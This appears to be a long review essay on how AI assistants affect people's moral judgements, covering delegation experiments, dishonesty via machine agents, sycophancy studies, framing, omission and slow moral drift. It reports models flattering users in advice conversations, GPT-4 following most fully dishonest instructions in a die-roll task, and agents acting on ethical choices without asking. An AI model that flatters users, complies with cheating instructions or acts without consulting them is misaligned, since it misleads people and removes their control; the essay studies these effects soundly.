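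Assigning advice at random is difficult because no ethics committee should let researchers decide by coin toss whether to tell Dana to report Marek. But since assistants are inconsistent, the researchers could submit each description to an assistant ten times, keep only the cases in which it favored each side at least twice, and pick one of its replies at random. Participants would then see only advice that they might have received at home. This would limit the findings to more evenly balanced cases, but it would not bias the comparison, since the researchers would select the cases before assigning anyone to a group.

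One group of participants would get only the assistant's verdict, and a second would get the verdict with its reasons. A third would spend the same amount of time writing about the decision without advice. A fourth could talk to a friend of their choice, who would first record a rating privately so that researchers could compare the weight of the friend's advice with the weight of the assistant's. All participants would rate the options again that day and the next, and all would stay in the analysis, whether or not they remembered the advice.

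Well before the decision was due, the researchers would tell every participant who had received the assistant's advice that it had also recommended the opposite. They would ask for another rating, then show the other reply. This keeps participants from acting on one-sided advice. It also discredits the assistant as a source, so the new rating helps show whether participants had deferred to the assistant or been persuaded by its arguments. After the deadline, participants would report what they did and whether they stood by it, and would judge a similar case without help. Because the advised participants would all have seen both replies by then, their actions could show the effect of consulting an assistant, but not the effect of one verdict over the other.

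The test would need about 350 people in each of four groups, or 1,400 in total, to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between the gap for bare verdicts and the gap for reasoned ones. Groups that get no advice or talk to a friend would add to that total. Recruitment would probably mean screening several times as many people, since both the person and the assistant would have to be undecided.

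## Testing whether people choose to let the machine decide

In the advice experiments, participants had to reach a verdict themselves. Delegation experiments let participants either decide for themselves or hand the choice to a machine, and real money usually depends on the result. Researchers can count how many people delegate and test whether they treat others worse when they do.

Finding out why people let the assistant decide is harder, because they would press the same button whatever their reason. Dana might let it decide about Marek because it's late and she wants to go home, because she thinks it judges such things better than she does, or because she wants to tell Marek that the decision wasn't hers.

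### Ten dollars and a stranger

In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one person some money, and that person decides how much to pass on to a stranger, who can't refuse or retaliate. Someone who cared only about money would pass on nothing, but most people give something.

In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman (2025) gave participants $10 to divide with a recipient and let them have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. Using ChatGPT made the experiment much longer, so participants didn't choose it to save time. About 35% still chose it, and they transferred significantly less money.

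Participants with a more generous disposition were more likely to involve ChatGPT. Because they would normally give more, this difference probably makes the effect look smaller than it is. Tontrup and Sprigman also ran a control version that replaced ChatGPT with a simple computer program and kept every other step the same, to rule out the possibility that people give less whenever something stands between them and the recipient.

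Participants who assigned more responsibility for the transfer to ChatGPT were more likely to involve it. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that many people believe an AI can take over some of their moral responsibility. The causation could also run the other way, since a person who has just kept most of the money has a reason to say that ChatGPT shares the blame. These ratings reflect the givers' views, and the recipients may have assigned responsibility differently.

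### Two charities and some wiggle room

In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) studied a choice with no selfish option. Participants chose whether the researchers would donate, in their name, $5 for a mosquito net for one child or $7 for vitamin A for seven children. If they did nothing for 20 seconds, the money went to the net. They could also delegate the choice. Some could delegate it to an AI, and others to another participant, whose own choice would then apply to both of them. Participants who delegated never learned which charity got the money.

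In the first experiment, with 800 people who were mostly students in Karlsruhe, 17% delegated to the AI and 7% to the other participant. The second had about 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, some of whom made only a hypothetical choice. Afterwards, everyone rated from 1 to 5 how well an AI can make moral decisions.

| Delegate on offer | Donation | Share who delegated | Rating of AI's moral ability |
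| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | Real | 29.7% | 2.81 |
| AI | Hypothetical | 25.9% | 2.63 |
| Another participant | Real | 15.9% | 2.47 |
| Another participant | Hypothetical | 20.7% | 2.47 |

Both delegates saved people the same effort, so laziness can't explain why more people chose the AI. Consideration for the other participant doesn't explain it either. In a follow-up, the researchers told some people that the other participant had already chosen and wouldn't have to do anything, and this made almost no difference.

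In Hüholt and Szech's study, delegation to AI fell from 29.7% when the money was real to 25.9% when the choice was hypothetical, a drop of about 13%. They write that it was 40% less likely, but that figure comes from a statistic that compares the change for the AI with the change for the human delegate. When the money became real, choices of the human delegate fell slightly more than choices of the AI rose, which the researchers had not predicted.

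They attribute the higher ratings to "moral wiggle room", uncertainty that lets people do what suits them and still think well of themselves. In a common test, a participant chooses between two payments and can click to see how each would affect someone else. A participant who doesn't click can take the larger payment without knowing whether it hurts the other person. Hua (2026) has registered a trial that uses this measure, *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*. With an AI, the uncertainty is about how well it judges. Someone who wants to hand off a hard choice can decide that the AI is good at such choices, which is hard to disprove.

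Participants were randomly assigned a delegate, so the option to delegate to an AI must have caused the higher ratings. But the effect is small, and all four averages are below the midpoint of the scale. Participants may instead have raised their ratings because the researchers seemed to vouch for the AI by letting it give away real money. Researchers could test this by asking people to rate an AI that makes real donations on someone else's behalf, so that the raters have no decision of their own to excuse.

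The reasons people gave in the first experiment fit both self-deception and honest trust. Of those who delegated to the AI, 44% wrote that it would make a better decision, and 19% that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, the figures were 4% and 44%. But far more people chose the AI, so the 19% and 44% who wanted to hand over responsibility were about 13 and 12 people. The additional people who chose the AI were mostly those who said it would decide better, although the researchers had told them nothing about how it worked. It was a neural network trained to imitate the choices of other participants, even though fewer people were willing to delegate to another participant.

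### Reporting a die roll through a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) reports 13 experiments with over 8,000 participants in all. Several tested honesty with a die-roll task. In each of ten rounds, a participant saw a die roll on a screen and reported the number, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2 and so on up to six. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total and reporting ten sixes earned 60, so participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying.

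Some participants reported the numbers themselves, and others instructed a machine to do it in one of three ways.

| How participants reported | What they had to do | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In person | Enter each number | 95% |
| Explicit rules | State what the machine should report for each face of the die | About 75% |
| Examples | Choose an honest, partly honest or dishonest set of past reports for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
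| A broad goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12% to 16% |

In the first experiment, people were randomly assigned to use a machine or not, so the instructions themselves must have caused the differences. In the second, people could choose whether to delegate, and about half did, regardless of how they could instruct the machine. The figures for those who delegated were much the same as in the first experiment.

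The 12% to 16% figure needs careful interpretation, because only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the far end, counted as honest. People who set the dial at random would have been classed as honest 14% of the time. Participants clearly weren't all choosing at random, since the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* reports that between a third and a half chose maximum profit. But people who chose the setting next to full accuracy were also classed as cheats, perhaps without having had any clear idea of what the machine would do. Köbis and colleagues also compared the reported numbers without sorting people into honest and dishonest, and their main findings held.

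These results show that people become less honest when they have some distance from the act, not that they trust a machine's moral judgement. Participants could see the roll, so they already knew the honest answer and didn't need the machine to tell them. Someone who turns the dial to "maximize profit" has also made the decision already, and would be annoyed if the machine reported honestly instead. In a supplementary experiment, participants saw the agents' past reports before choosing among them, and preferred the dishonest agents. Dana would be doing something similar if she told her assistant to "make sure I look like the stronger candidate" and left it to work out that this meant reporting Marek.

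A related experiment produced the same effect without a vague instruction. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) had people make choices that would train an algorithm, and varied how much each person's choices influenced it. People chose more selfishly when their choices had less influence.

It is less clear that machines are worse than human helpers in this respect. When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, as they would to ChatGPT, about a quarter asked for some cheating. In the die-roll task, they asked human and machine agents for about the same amount of cheating. In a second task, reporting earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross, they told machines to declare 83% of the income and humans 85%. The agents differed far more in how often they complied. In the die-roll task, people followed 42% of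 the fully dishonest instructions, while GPT-4 followed 93%. GPT-4 and the other language models tested are now several generations old, and newer ones may refuse more often or less often.

### Disliking the idea and doing it anyway

Surveys had suggested that few people would want a machine to make moral decisions. In most of the nine studies in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018), people judged whether a machine or a human should make a decision about someone's life or freedom. In the first study, about 240 people rated how acceptable it was for a human driver or a computer program to make life-and-death decisions on the road. The driver scored 4.33 out of 5 and the program 2.80. Other studies in the paper found the same aversion in parole, medicine and war, even when the machine's decision turned out well, though people minded less if the machine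 only advised. A later paper by Myers and Everett, *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, links distrust of AI moral advisers to the expectation that they will put the greatest total benefit first.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because people can dislike machine decisions on average while a large minority still hand theirs over. Even with real donations, 70% of the people who could delegate to the AI kept the decision. Why the AI was more popular than the human delegate still needs explaining.

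One possible explanation is that what people say about imaginary cases differs from what they do when the stakes are real. Hüholt and Szech's hypothetical choices suggest that this can explain only part of the gap, because the AI was already 5 points ahead when nothing was at stake. Real donations increased its lead to 14 points.

The choice of human alternative may matter more. Bigman and Gray compared machines with the people who normally make such decisions, whereas Hüholt and Szech compared an AI with a randomly chosen stranger. A person could, without contradiction, prefer a doctor to a machine and a machine to a stranger. Offering a charity expert as the human delegate would test this.

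Hüholt and Szech emphasise the person's role instead. Someone who reads about a parole decision can prefer a human decider without having to make the decision themselves. When people face the hard choice themselves, handing it to a machine becomes more attractive. In their second experiment, 41% of those who found the choice very difficult delegated it, compared with 17% of those who found it very easy. This result fits their explanation but doesn't show that the person's role affects delegation, because all their participants faced the choice themselves.

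Attitudes may also have changed since 2018, when hardly anyone had talked to a capable chatbot. Researchers could test all these explanations together by asking the same people, in random order, whether an AI should choose between the charities for others and whether they want it to choose on their own behalf.

### Whether other people accept the excuse

Delegating a decision seems to make people feel less responsible for it. In Hüholt and Szech's study, people who delegated reported less responsibility than people who decided for themselves, and the difference was larger for those who delegated to an AI (about 1 point on the five-point scale) than to a human (0.76). But people who felt less responsible to begin with may have been more willing to delegate.

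In some experiments, observers were less willing to shift responsibility from a person to an AI than to another human. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people assigned more responsibility for a bad outcome to a human who had worked with an AI than to one who had worked with another human. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that when someone followed selfish advice, observers shifted slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one (average scores of 36 and 38).

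Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked a representative sample of people in the United Kingdom about the dictator game. People considered the same division of money less appropriate if a language model had made it on someone's behalf than if the person had made it directly. But Hüholt and Szech cite an experiment in which people who delegated a task that went badly got a milder punishment if the delegate was a machine. So Dana can't count on the office accepting her explanation, even if she believes it.

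### Separating the three motives

None of these experiments can show how many people delegate to save effort, how many because they trust the machine, and how many to escape blame. An experiment that varied each motive separately could measure this.

Suppose researchers ask participants to divide a £10 bonus between two workers, one who finished more of a job and one who spent longer on it. The participants can't keep any of the money, but one of the workers will probably feel cheated. Participants can divide the bonus themselves or leave it to a delegate, and the researchers randomly assign three features of the situation.

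| Motive | What the researchers vary | What would point to the motive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saving effort | Delegators can leave early, or must stay and do another task of the same length | More people delegate when they can leave |
| Trusting the machine | The delegate is an AI assistant or a random draw | More people delegate to the assistant |
| Escaping blame | The workers learn the participant's first name and the division; some also learn whether the participant delegated it | More people delegate when the workers will find out that they did |

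The last comparison works because delegating can't protect participants from the workers' blame if the workers never hear about it. Participants could also delegate less when the workers will be told, if they expect the workers to resent being judged by a machine and would rather hide that they used one. A third group of workers should learn nothing about who made the division. Participants who delegate when paired with this group can't be avoiding anyone else's blame, although they may be avoiding their own guilt.

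A yes-or-no choice doesn't show how much people care, so the researchers should also measure how much participants would pay to keep the decision. Each participant would fill in a list of choices such as "decide yourself and pay 20p, or leave it to the delegate", with prices rising to £1. Other lines would offer to pay participants for deciding, in case they would rather avoid the choice. The computer would pick one line at random and carry it out, so participants would have no reason to misstate what they want. If people will pay an average of 30p to decide when the workers don't hear about the delegation and 10p when they do, the cover people get from workers knowing they delegated is worth 20p on average.

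*Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2024) comes closest to testing this, but it measured how much people would pay for advice. Players in games that pit self-interest against the common good were willing to pay more for a human's advice than for an AI's. The amount people would pay would also reflect whether they simply want to make the decision themselves. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people's preferences about AI agents depended partly on how much they valued taking part in an activity, as well as on trust and money.

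To test for wiggle room, half of the participants would rate the AI's moral judgement before hearing that they could delegate, and the other half would rate it afterwards. Higher ratings from the second group would suggest that some of the trust is an excuse for delegating. If about a quarter of people delegate, the study would need around 3,500 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points in the delegation rate between two of the three versions of what the workers learn.

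### Decisions that nobody handed over

Participants in these experiments knew there was a choice to make, even when they had to use a machine. But an AI agent, which uses tools such as email to carry out tasks with many steps, may encounter an ethical decision partway through a task, when its user isn't watching. If Dana tells an agent to "sort out the expenses and deal with any problems", it may email the manager about Marek before Dana knows there is anything to decide.

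*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests when agents stop to ask, using 156 scenarios in which a model can act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. All ten models stopped to ask less often when they had to carry out a task than when they only judged whether a proposed action should go ahead. Asking the same question in equivalent ways changed how often a model acted by up to 52.5 percentage points. The scenarios aren't specifically moral, but many differ in things that matter morally, such as what is at stake and whether the action can be undone. The models followed explicit rules almost perfectly, so Dana could protect herself with an instruction never to contact anyone about a colleague, but she would have to think of it beforehand.

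Users may not notice such decisions afterwards either. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) examined online posts about OpenClaw, an agent that users set up, leave running and check later. It sorted the posts into six groups by the values users raised. In four groups, the posts were mostly about things users can configure, and less about what the agent does on its own. This may be because users care more about the settings, or because they seldom see what the agent does on its own.

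A researcher would therefore have to start from the agent's log and mark each point where it chose between options that treat somebody differently. The researcher would then show the user each situation without the agent's choice, and ask what they would have done and whether they would have wanted the agent to ask them. To compare agents, the researcher could give each one the same test account with a few planted dilemmas, such as a false mileage claim in a pile of receipts.

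## Measuring influence on how the question is framed

An assistant that agrees with its user does not change her verdict. The weight of advice is undefined when the two agree exactly and of little use when they nearly agree. If Dana rates the case for reporting Marek at 70 out of 100, the assistant rates it at 80, and she ends at 90, the formula gives a weight of 2, which has no sensible interpretation. A yes-or-no test would show only that she said yes twice. But she may now be surer, think worse of Marek, and have forgotten that she could talk to him first.

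Counting changed answers picks up little influence when the adviser and user agree, as a study of a much simpler task shows. Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, had people judge whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, showed them an AI's answer, and let them change their own. They changed it in 33% of trials when the AI disagreed and in 0.3% when it agreed. To detect the influence of an assistant that agrees with the user, researchers have to compare people who got different replies, or measure something other than the verdict.

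### When the assistant takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared people who got different replies. They first measured how often 11 language models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions such as forging a signature, and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was wrong. In all 2,000 posts, readers had decided that the poster was wrong.

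Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but this figure is probably in percentage points. The models approved of 51% of the Reddit posts and 47% of the harmful actions, and on the requests for advice they were "48%" above a human rate of 39%. Those three numbers average about 49. The figure for the Reddit posts can't be a relative increase, because the researchers had picked posts that readers condemned, so the human approval rate was 0%. If the advice figure is also in percentage points, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in those requests, more than twice the human rate. The models are also old by now. They were tested between March and August 2025, according to the 2025 preprint of the same title.

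The measure leaves out many of the replies that matter most for framing, because it counts only those that explicitly endorse or reject the action. For the median model, the advice figure rests on 885 of the 3,027 requests. If Dana asks how to word her report and the assistant just tells her, it has accepted that she should write one. The researchers classed such replies as implicit endorsement and set them aside, along with neutral ones. They had good reason to, because according to the preprint, two human raters agreed 84% of the time on whether a reply explicitly endorsed or rejected an action, but only 49% when they also had to recognise implicit and neutral replies.

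The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit quarrels and read a reply that either took their side or blamed them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Afterwards, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after agreement than after disapproval.

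| Experiment | Participants | Conviction of being right | Willingness to apologise or repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

After a flattering reply, 50% of participants apologised or admitted fault in their letters to the other person in the quarrel, compared with 75% after a critical reply.

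Random assignment lets this design detect an effect that a search for changed verdicts would miss. But nobody in the experiments got a neutral reply or no reply, so the gap could come from criticism making people contrite, flattery making them sure they were right, or both. In the live chat, the percentages imply average ratings of about 4.2 after criticism and 5.2 after agreement. Someone who had talked to nobody might have given a rating near either figure. The researchers also chose live-chat conflicts in which either side could have a case, so a participant who declined to apologise was not necessarily wrong.

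Judging from the chat records, the two versions seem to have differed in more than their verdicts. The preprint reports that the flattering version mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, far less often than the critical version did. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this omission helps explain why people became less willing to make amends. That is plausible, but the same instruction produced both the omission and the favourable verdict, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Testing a version that took the user's side but also explained how the other person might see things would help separate them.

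Participants preferred the flattering replies. In the live chat and the experiment that varied tone, those who received them were 13% more likely to say they would come back with a similar question. Their trust in the AI's competence was 6% to 8% higher and in its integrity 6% to 9% higher, or about half a point on a scale from 0 to 7. Across all three experiments, participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They seldom remarked on the bias. In written comments, 7% of those who saw the flattering version called it objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of the others.

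However, people's trust in a reply is a poor guide to its influence on them. People trusted a reply more when the researchers labelled it as human than when they labelled the same reply as AI, but the label made no significant difference to how much the reply influenced people's judgement of themselves.

### How often assistants flatter people who want guidance

An automated grader found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the personal guidance conversations that Anthropic sampled in March and April 2026. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. In a typical case, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong although it had only the user's account.

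These rates are much lower than the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found on the Reddit posts, but the two studies measured different things. Anthropic's sample included questions about health and money, and many of its users had done nothing wrong. The grader was also a Claude model, so it may have been lenient.

Sycophancy appeared in 18% of conversations in which users pushed back against Claude, and in 9% of those in which they didn't. Users pushed back most often about relationships (21% of conversations, against an average of 15% in other domains). Anthropic attributes the higher rate of sycophancy under pushback to Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic, combined with hearing only one side of a story. Part of the difference may come from the scoring. The grader checked, among other things, whether Claude kept its position when challenged, and Claude can't fail that test if the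 user never challenges it.

Anthropic used the patterns of pushback to write artificial conversations about relationships for training. Claude Opus 4.7 was then sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, and less often in the other domains too. Another new model, Claude Mythos Preview, also did better than its predecessors. To make the test hard, Anthropic had each model continue a real conversation in which an earlier Claude model had already flattered the user. Choosing conversations in which older models had failed may favour the newer ones, and Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

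An assistant can avoid flattery and still accept the user's framing, for example by frankly comparing the ways Dana could report Marek. Anthropic describes one case in which a newer model went beyond the question. When a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched its answer back and forth under pressure. Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out the anxious thoughts the user had described earlier. This is a single selected example, and Anthropic doesn't report how often such responses occur.

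*ELEPHANT* (2025), a set of measures of sycophancy in advice, scores framing directly. It counts replies that accept the user's description of the situation, and eight models did so in 90% of their replies. But the user's description is often correct. *FIGS* (2026) tested the score on replies of known quality and found that, when the replies varied in how they delivered the message, even correct ones scored high, so the score didn't separate them from flattery. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found that the same measures give different results through a company's chat website than through the programming interface that researchers usually use, so a published rate may not describe what ordinary users get.

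### Values that the user didn't bring

The values that a reply appeals to also frame the question. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used Claude models to label the values in 308,210 conversations with Claude from February 2025 that called for judgement and not just facts. They counted any normative consideration that seemed to guide a reply, even if the reply only implied it. For example, when a user complains that a job doesn't match its description, Claude might suggest reshaping the role, which implies that taking charge is important, or learning new skills, which puts professional growth first.

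The researchers found 3,307 distinct values. The most common were helpfulness, clarity and the like, but others depended heavily on the topic. "Healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" appeared far more often in relationship advice than elsewhere. If a woman asks what she owes her mother, a reply about boundaries shifts the question to what limits she should set, while a reply about gratitude keeps it on what she owes, though she may decide to visit on Sunday either way.

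In conversations where users expressed values, Claude supported those values about two thirds of the time, reframed them in one in ten conversations, and resisted them in one in twelve. Claude and the user expressed the same value in 20.1% of the conversations in which Claude was supportive, 15.3% of those in which it reframed the user's values, and 1.2% of those in which it strongly resisted them. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this mirroring is appropriate or sycophantic.

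Their labels also don't show whether the user or Claude raised a value first, which anyone studying framing would need to know. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded users' values only when users stated them outright, but they recorded Claude's values even when Claude only implied them. So a value that seems to come from Claude may have been on the user's mind from the start.

### What the answer leaves out

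Every answer omits something, so measuring omission requires an outside standard for what the answer should have included. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026), by researchers in a consortium of religious universities led by Brigham Young University (BYU), bases its standard on a survey of 1,125 US adults. The researchers asked respondents to imagine various questions coming up between two ordinary people, and to say whether they would expect the answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders.

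The researchers then asked 27 language models 150 of these questions, such as "Is it okay for friends to lie to each other?", and used another model to check the answers for any mention of religion. On average, 8.4% of the answers mentioned it.

BYU announced that all major models "ignore" faith, which overstates the result. The researchers started with 343 questions and kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch between people's expectations and the models' answers, so they were bound to find a large gap. People's average rating was close to "maybe". Also, someone who expects religion to come up between friends may not want it from a chatbot. The paper is also inconsistent about where the omission is worst. Grief is listed in one passage among the themes in which models mention religion more often, and in another among those with the fewest mentions.

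Even recognising an omission takes judgement. In one published example, a user who had made many mistakes in the past year asked GPT-5.4 what to do. The reply suggests sorting the mistakes into things to fix, people to apologise to and things that can't change. Wingate and colleagues present the reply as containing no religion, and it leaves out confession, repentance and absolution. But it ends by suggesting talking to a therapist, a mentor or a "spiritual advisor", and their scoring rule gives full credit for any mention of a religious leader.

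The example still illustrates framing by omission well, because the reply is sensible and turns guilt into a list of tasks. But the benchmark scores only the models' answers, so it can't show whether people who read such answers think less about repentance afterwards.

### Help with the wording

An assistant can influence how someone sees a question even when the person only wants help with writing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers set up to argue for one side. Their posts leaned toward that side, and their answers to a later questionnaire shifted the same way.

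Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* (2026), which reports two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Again, people's attitudes moved towards the position the suggestions favoured. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, adds that most participants were unaware of the influence. Williams-Ceci says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that alerting people to the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

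These experiments concern public policy, and the researchers biased the suggestions on purpose. But Dana is in a similar position when she asks the assistant to word her email. If it suggests the phrase "fraudulent claims" and she accepts it, she may start to think of the mileage as fraud. A study of verdicts would not detect this effect, because she had already made her decision and had not asked for an opinion.

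### Three ways to measure framing

Suppose Dana leans towards reporting Marek both before and after talking to an AI assistant. The assistant agreed with her, quoted the expenses policy, argued that honest colleagues bear the cost, and listed three ways to report him.

A researcher could ask her to list, before and after the conversation, all the considerations that bear on the decision and all her options. Her first list of considerations might contain the cost to the firm, the risk to Marek's job, his separation, and her own interest in the promotion. Her second might contain the cost to the firm, the risk to his job, the expenses policy, and fairness to colleagues. Only two of the six different considerations are on both lists, and she has dropped his separation and her own conflict of interest. Counting the considerations would miss this change because both lists have four. She might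 also no longer list talking to Marek as an option.

However, writing the first list could change the conversation. Dana may mention the promotion to the assistant only because she has just written it down. Researchers can check for this by asking a random half of participants for a first list, then comparing the lists that both halves write after the conversation. People also leave things out when they write the same list twice, so another group should write both lists with no conversation in between. If the separation is missing from Dana's second list, she may have forgotten it or decided that it doesn't excuse him. The researcher can show her the first list at the end and ask about each missing item, though she may make up an explanation on the spot.

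The researcher can also trace where Dana's reasons came from. A week later, she explains her decision, and the researcher checks her original list and the chat record to see where each reason first appeared. If she gives the four reasons on her second list, two came from her and two first appeared in the assistant's reply.

But Dana might have thought of her honest colleagues without help. To estimate how often people do, researchers could give everyone the same case and include the argument about colleagues in only half of the replies. If 70% of those who read the argument later cite it, and 40% of those who didn't read it do too, reading it raised the share by 30 percentage points. More than half of the people who cited the argument after reading it would have thought of it anyway. Coders also have to decide when two phrases express the same reason, such as whether "he's cheating" in Dana's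 message already makes the same point as "fraud" in the reply.

Tracing works worst with a flattering assistant. If the assistant only repeats Dana's own reasons with more conviction, tracing attributes none of the reasons in her final account to the assistant. The method also can't detect that she has stopped thinking about the promotion, because it only traces the reasons she still gives.

Researchers can better detect which options a person no longer considers by asking for ones the assistant never mentioned. After the conversation, the researcher asks Dana what else she could do. If she suggests talking to Marek, or leaving the matter to the office manager because she and Marek are rivals for a post, the assistant's list hasn't limited her thinking. If she can think only of other ways to report him, the list may have limited her, but the researcher would need to know how many options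 people name when they haven't used an assistant.

The question tells Dana that there are other options, so it tests whether she can find them when prompted, not whether she would have thought of them unprompted. An open question about what she could do should therefore come first. The scoring can also mislead, because an assistant that lists ten options leaves its user little to add, and she would score worse than someone whose assistant listed two. It would be fairer to have a panel list reasonable options beforehand and count how many each participant names, whether she or the assistant thought of them first. But the panel's own framing would then affect the scores, since a panel of managers, for example, might never think of the private talk.

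All three measures would be more informative in an experiment that kept the verdict the same. Everyone who leaned towards reporting a colleague would get a reply that agreed and listed some options, but half would get a longer list that included talking to the colleague first. If people named that option afterwards, it would show only that they remembered the list, so researchers should compare how sure people are, how much they blame the colleague, and what they do. If 45% of people talked to the colleague first after seeing the shorter list and 60% did after seeing the longer one, about 170 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

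## Detecting slow change in one person's moral reasoning

Suppose that after the situation with Marek, Dana keeps taking ethical decisions to the assistant, perhaps once a month. Each reply might change her thinking only slightly, but the changes could add up. Drift is this kind of gradual change in a person's moral judgement or reasoning over months of use. Sharma and colleagues suggest that it could reinforce itself, because someone who acts on values that aren't their own ends up in situations that reflect those values. If Dana reports Marek and becomes team leader, she will spend the next year among people who expect her to enforce the rules, and she may come to believe that she always wanted to enforce them.

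### Why Dana might not notice

Each step is smaller than her ordinary variation from day to day. Suppose she rates how wrong various acts are from 0 to 100, and people's scores on this test have a standard deviation of 20 points. A monthly drift of 0.02 standard deviations would move her score by 0.4 points a month, or about 5 points in a year. But if the correlation between people's scores on two occasions is 0.7, a single score typically differs from the person's own average by about 11 points for temporary reasons, such as sleeping badly or having just read about a fraud case.

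There is also usually no record of a person's moral views from before she used an assistant, because few people wrote them down. A trial that starts now will mostly recruit people who have already used one for a year or more. It can show whether restricting the assistant slows or reverses a change, but not what happened when they first started using it.

Asking Dana what she used to think doesn't fill the gap, because people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. In 1973 the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman reported an experiment in which a group discussion changed high-school students' minds about school busing. Afterward, the students recalled their original views as close to their new ones. The trolley participants' guesses about their unaided verdicts were similarly biased. *PAUSE* (2026), a self-reflection questionnaire for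 AI users, includes questions comparing life before and after AI but sensibly leaves them unscored.

Even a perfect memory wouldn't help Dana notice a change in her view if her standard had changed with it. Health researchers call this response shift. A patient who has lived with an illness for a year may rate her health as highly as she did before it, because she now means something different by good health. In January, Dana might give herself 7 out of 10 for thinking moral questions through, meaning that she lies awake over them and rings her sister. In December she might give herself another 7, meaning only that she reads the assistant's reply to the end. Her ratings could also change when her views haven't, because a year of reading the assistant's moderately worded replies may lead her to avoid the ends of the scale.

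Researchers can partly avoid this problem by asking her to compare acts instead of rating them. If she used to think that informing on a friend was worse than padding expenses, and now thinks the reverse, a new way of using the scale can't explain the change. They can also have other people score her January and December answers by the same standard. Asking her whether she has changed for the better is much less useful, because she would judge by her new standard.

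### Verdicts, reasons and deciding alone

A year of advice from an AI assistant might change Dana's verdicts, so that she reports colleagues she would once have spoken to in private. Researchers can detect this by asking her to judge new cases at intervals. They should also record what the assistant recommends in each case, because an average can hide the change. If the assistant is stricter than she is about money and more lenient about family, moving towards its views would make her harsher in some cases and softer in others, and her average score might stay the same.

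Her verdicts could also stay the same while her reasons change. She may always have thought she should visit her mother on Sundays, at first because she owed it to her mother and later because the visits were good for her own wellbeing. A test that records only verdicts would miss this. Researchers would need to ask for her reasons and test them with an altered case, such as one in which the visits leave her exhausted.

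Or Dana might give the same verdicts for the same reasons while she has the assistant, but struggle without it. Only a test without the assistant can detect this. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) argues that any claim about a change in human ability requires periodic measurements of the person working alone, such as short tasks without AI. The companies also replace their models during the year, so Dana's decisions with the assistant could get better because the assistant improved, even if she got worse.

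### Losing a skill or practising it

The argument that unaided judgement will suffer comes mainly from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who describes "moral deskilling" in papers from 2013 and 2015. She draws on virtue ethics, in which people acquire good judgement by repeatedly noticing what matters in a situation, weighing it and answering for the result. If a technology does this for them, they get less practice, and the skill weakens or never forms. On this view, Dana loses practice each time the assistant works out what to say to Marek. As team leader, she will have to settle quarrels in meetings, where she won't have time to consult it.

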